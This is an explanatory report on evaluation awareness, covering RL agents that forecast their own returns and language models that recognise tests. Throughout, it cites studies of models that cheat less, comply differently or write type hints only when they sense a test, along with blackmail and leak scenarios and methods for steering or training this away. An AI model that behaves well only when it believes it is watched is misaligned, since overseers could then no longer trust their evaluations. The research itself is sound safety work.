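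Choosing among finished agents causes a more predictable bias. Suppose 20 agents all have a true return of 50, and their forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. For an agent picked at random, the forecast is more than 8.2 points too high 5% of the time. If the engineer instead deploys the agent with the highest forecast, this rises to 64%.

One valid alternative is to calibrate on whole training runs. The engineer would train 19 agents independently from scratch, each with its own evaluator, and measure each one's final forecasting error in deployment. A twentieth agent trained in the same way would be exchangeable with them, provided the engineer didn't select it for its results. This takes 19 full training runs and enough deployment runs to measure 19 returns accurately.

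It often takes fewer resources to freeze the one agent that matters, along with its evaluator, and test that agent on fresh deployment runs. The forecasts can still reduce the number of runs needed. The engineer averages the forecasts over many start states, then adds the average of return minus forecast in the fresh runs, much as SureSim corrects simulated scores with real trials. The estimate is unbiased even if the evaluator is poor. If returns have a standard deviation of 20 and their differences from the forecasts have a standard deviation of 10, reaching a standard error of 1 takes 100 runs instead of 400.

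However, the forecasts can account only for differences between start states. If returns vary because the agent collides at random on one run in a hundred, even a perfect evaluator can't remove that variation, and the test still takes about 400 runs.

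## Agents that can tell a test from real use

In EvA-RL's full name, "evaluation-aware" describes the training method. The agent gets no information about whether it is being evaluated. Researchers who study language models, however, use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's recognition that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) point out in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that benchmarks assume behaviour in a test is informative about behaviour in real use, and that a model can break this assumption by behaving differently in the two settings.

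### Why EvA-RL's agents act alike in both settings

In the main experiments by Deshmukh and colleagues, the policy receives the current state and nothing else, and the assessment environment has the same states and dynamics as deployment. From a given start state $s_0$, any particular sequence of $n$ steps therefore has the same probability in both:

$$\prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

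A short run can still miss later behavior, as with the two cars that behaved differently only after the slip road. But the agent can't behave differently in a test than in real use, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two.

The exception is a state that occurs only in the test. In the navigation task with changed dynamics, the agent is assessed in an open field with steps of 0.4, and deployment adds obstacles and shortens the steps to 0.2. The state is the agent's position, which reveals neither difference. However, deployment always starts at the point (0.05, 0.05). If every move has exactly its stated length and a blocked move leaves the agent in place, the agent can reach only 25 points in the square during deployment. An assessment run that starts outside these points visits positions that deployment never reaches, and the policy's actions there could change without affecting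 the deployment return. Those actions are connected to the policy's actions at the 25 points only through the smoothness of the network.

### An input that marks the test

An agent can tell a test from real use if its state $s$ is extended with an entry $c$ that equals 1 in a test and 0 in real use. For a car, $c$ could indicate the presence of cones on a test track or the texture of simulated asphalt. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, c)$, and a large enough network can learn two unrelated ways of driving, one for each value of $c$.

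EvA-RL's penalty corrects this only if training includes real use. Suppose the forecasts are exact in simulated traffic but 30 points too high in real traffic, and a fraction $\rho$ of the deployment runs in training use real traffic. The average penalty is then $\beta \rho \cdot 30^2$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is 9 points if all the runs use real traffic, 0.09 if 1% do, and zero if training uses only the simulator.

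Even full coverage doesn't make the agent behave the same way in tests and in real use. The evaluator can learn to subtract the 30 points, as with the busy road, but this removes only the penalty and not the difference in driving. An engineer who watched careful driving on the test track would be wrong to expect the same on the road. The engineer needs behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls "evaluation invariance".

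Testing more doesn't help much if the tests rarely contain the feature that changes the behaviour. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers two models that behave identically except when some feature is present. The feature appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of real ones, and it changes the expected loss by $L$, on a scale from 0 to 1. After $m$ random tests, any estimate of the risk in deployment has an average error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

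$$\frac{\delta L}{4} (1 - \varepsilon)^m .$$

Suppose it snows on one test drive in 10,000 but on half of a customer's drives, and one of two otherwise identical cars always fails in snow. After 1,000 test drives, the bound is 0.11, so the estimated failure rate for one of the cars would be off by an average of at least 11 percentage points.

This bound applies to testers who draw their inputs at random. Srivastava's bound for testers who choose their own inputs is only about 0.00002 with the same numbers. A tester who suspects that snow matters can choose to test in snow, but with a language model it is much harder to know which features of the input to vary.

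### How language models respond to signs of a test

Any detail of a language model's input can affect its output, so an implausible company name or a tidy multiple-choice format may be enough to mark a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The results come from a single environment tested over a couple of days, and peralice calls them very tentative.

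Agents can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Giving it the correct purpose and giving it an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

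*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) reports a similar split for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. When the model treated a request in its reasoning as a test of ability, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. So an evaluator who knows only that a model has recognised a test can't tell which way the result is biased, or by how much.

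### Steering the model during the test

If a model internally represents that it is being tested, an evaluator could try to remove that representation and watch what the model does. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model whose deployment behaviour they knew because they had trained it to behave that way.

Researchers taught a language model a harmless habit, which was to write type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The researchers first continued the model's pretraining on two sets of documents. One set described the model as having this habit, and the other described a particular cue as a sure sign of a test. They then reinforced type hints in evaluation settings with expert iteration, which means sampling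 many answers and training on those with the desired behaviour. The finished model wrote type hints more often in evaluation contexts than in deployment contexts.

The steering works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each piece of text. Heidari and colleagues, who rebuilt the steering direction for other models, used 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair implies a real user and the other an AI evaluator. If $a(x_i^+)$ and $a(x_i^-)$ are a layer's activations at the end of the two prompts, the direction is the average difference,

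$$v = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} \big( a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-) \big).$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes its answer pushes the model towards treating the situation as real use. Hua and colleagues found that this made their model behave during evaluation as it did in deployment. They computed $v$ from the original model, before the extra training taught it the type-hint habit, so $v$ couldn't simply encode "no type hints".

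It is less clear how well steering works on models without a planted habit. Heidari and colleagues tested the direction on six open-weight models. At the best layer, it ranked a test prompt as more test-like than a real conversation over 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But a prompt's ranking barely predicted whether the model mentioned a test in its answer. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Steering towards "test" made models mention tests more, but steering away from it had no consistent effect, perhaps because they already mentioned tests so rarely.

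*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Anthropic used steering to suppress features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. One would expect this if recognising the tests had been keeping its behaviour in check. But suppressing a feature can have side effects, and without deployment data no one can say whether the higher rate of misbehaviour is closer to the rate in real use.

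Steering also means that evaluators test one model and release another. The forecast then depends on the steered model behaving in the test as the unsteered model would in real use. Hua and colleagues could check this because they already knew how the unsteered model would behave in real use.

### Training a model to cooperate with evaluators

In *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* (2026), Li and Turner try to change what a model does when it recognises a test, without trying to stop it recognising tests. They want the model to help evaluators form accurate beliefs about how it will behave in deployment. Team Shard, the research group in the MATS mentoring programme that produced the work, doubts that realistic tests alone can solve evaluation gaming. Developers can build convincing coding tests from real usage data, but chief executives don't hand over records of their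 work, so tests of high-level business tasks will probably always look a little artificial.

The main method fine-tunes a model on synthetic documents that describe it as cooperating with evaluators. Another version needs no fine-tuning and puts the same message in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. For comparison, the researchers trained models on documents about unrelated facts and on documents that favoured sabotaging evaluations. They would release the same model they test, the one trained on cooperation documents, so this method avoids the mismatch between tested and released models that steering creates.

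They tested the method on the model from Hua and colleagues, a 49-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron, which also tended to use emoji with real users but not with evaluators. The table shows the percentage-point difference in each behaviour between answers in which the model mentioned being in a test and answers in which it didn't.

| Intervention | Type hints | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 47.8 |
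| Unrelated documents | 40.2 | 60.1 |
| Cooperation prompt | 8.9 | 23.3 |
| Cooperation documents | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Steering | 2.2 | 12.2 |

Steering did better on type hints and the cooperation documents did better on emoji, but only the emoji result is clear, because the 95% confidence intervals for type hints overlap. Unrelated documents moved the gap by 11 or 12 points, down in one case and up in the other, so a change of that size may have nothing to do with cooperation. The cooperation documents reduced the gap by around four times as much.

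In the team's first report, cooperation training closed 70% to 100% of the gap in five of eight combinations of model and task. The paper gives the same range for five of seven. In the other two, the cooperation documents did no better than unrelated documents or a prompt. Where the method worked, it tended to move behaviour in recognised tests towards behaviour elsewhere. A model that misbehaves when it doesn't mention a test should therefore start to look worse in the tests it does recognise, which is the purpose of the training.

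The effects of prompts were harder to interpret in scenarios that gave a model the chance to commit blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die. For Claude Opus 4, a cooperation prompt cut the gap from 47.2 to 14.9 points, while a prompt with the opposite message cut it only to 37.4. For GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, the cooperation prompt cut the gap from 8.9 points to almost zero, but the opposite prompt also cut it to 0.5, so the idea of cooperating probably didn't cause the drop.

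### What the gap measures

The gap in these experiments is the size of the difference

$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{test mentioned}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{test not mentioned}).$$

Both probabilities come from tests rather than deployment. Suppose a model recognises every test, and so misbehaves in 5% of them whether or not it mentions being tested, but misbehaves in 40% of real cases. Its gap is zero, although the tests understate its misbehaviour by 35 percentage points.

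A gap can also appear when awareness has no effect. For example, a model might write type hints in 80% of long programs and 20% of short ones, and mention a test in 75% of long tasks and 25% of short ones. With equal numbers of long and short tasks, 65% of the answers that mention a test have type hints, against 35% of the rest. This 30-point gap comes entirely from task length. Comparing with unrelated documents helps because the tasks stay the same, but the gap still doesn't measure behavior in deployment.

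The first problem is more serious, and the team acknowledges that a model can respond to a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams examined models with the type-hint habit after removing every detected mention of a test from their reasoning. Type hints were still more common in evaluation contexts, by 7.0 points for the Nemotron model and 65.3 points for a smaller Qwen3.5 model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a related pattern that the UK AI Security Institute found in two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

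Reading a model's activations might reveal that it has recognised a test even when it doesn't say so, though the evidence conflicts. Montoya and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, and got an AUROC of 0.81 on Nemotron and 0.71 on Qwen3.5, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Donnelly and colleagues trained another Qwen3.5 model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test. Neither probes nor two other kinds of tool could reliably predict which answers would have the sign. Telling whether a model recognised a particular test is probably harder than telling test contexts from deployment contexts in general.

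The section sign is also an imperfect label. Without special instructions, it appeared on 91% of answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test and 8% of answers to real users, but on none of the answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The original Qwen3.5 model mentioned the purpose of the evaluation in 14% of its answers to those requests.

Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen do, can be done without knowing what the model recognised. But it needs real cases that pose the same kind of decision as the test, and those are likely to be scarce for rare and dangerous situations.

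### Objections to cooperation training

In the online discussion of the cooperation results, one critic pointed out that Anthropic already does something similar. The company's constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave, includes the principle that a model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.7 also describes itself as cooperating with evaluations. Because evaluation awareness remains a concern with Claude models, the critic doubted that prompts or more documents of this kind would be enough for future ones. The team replied that the constitution was one of their inspirations, and that it is hard to tell how far a model's description of itself reflects its behaviour, or how much worse the problem would be without that principle. They expect cooperation training to reduce the problem somewhat further when used alongside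 other methods.

The team and a critic also disagreed about whether cooperation can persist in a model with harmful goals. The team thinks it can, because a disposition that operates only in evaluations might be strong enough to override those goals there. They compare it to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to help with one thing it would normally refuse without changing its general behaviour. The critic answered that developers can describe cooperation in documents but can't optimise for it directly, so the resulting disposition may be weak. Later large-scale reinforcement learning could overpower it, especially since training tasks and evaluations often look alike.

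EvA-RL has an advantage here, at least in principle, because its penalty is based on a measured forecasting error instead of a description of good conduct. To use the same approach, a language-model developer would need, during training, some equivalent of deployment returns from real use.

Another commenter questioned whether training on documents changes the right part of the model. Such training mainly changes the model's predictions about how the assistant character it plays will behave. Reinforcement learning on tasks may instead build test-specific behaviour into general skills, such as following a plan, which every character shares. The commenter suggested training a model to play several characters, applying one kind of training to a single character, and measuring how much the others change.
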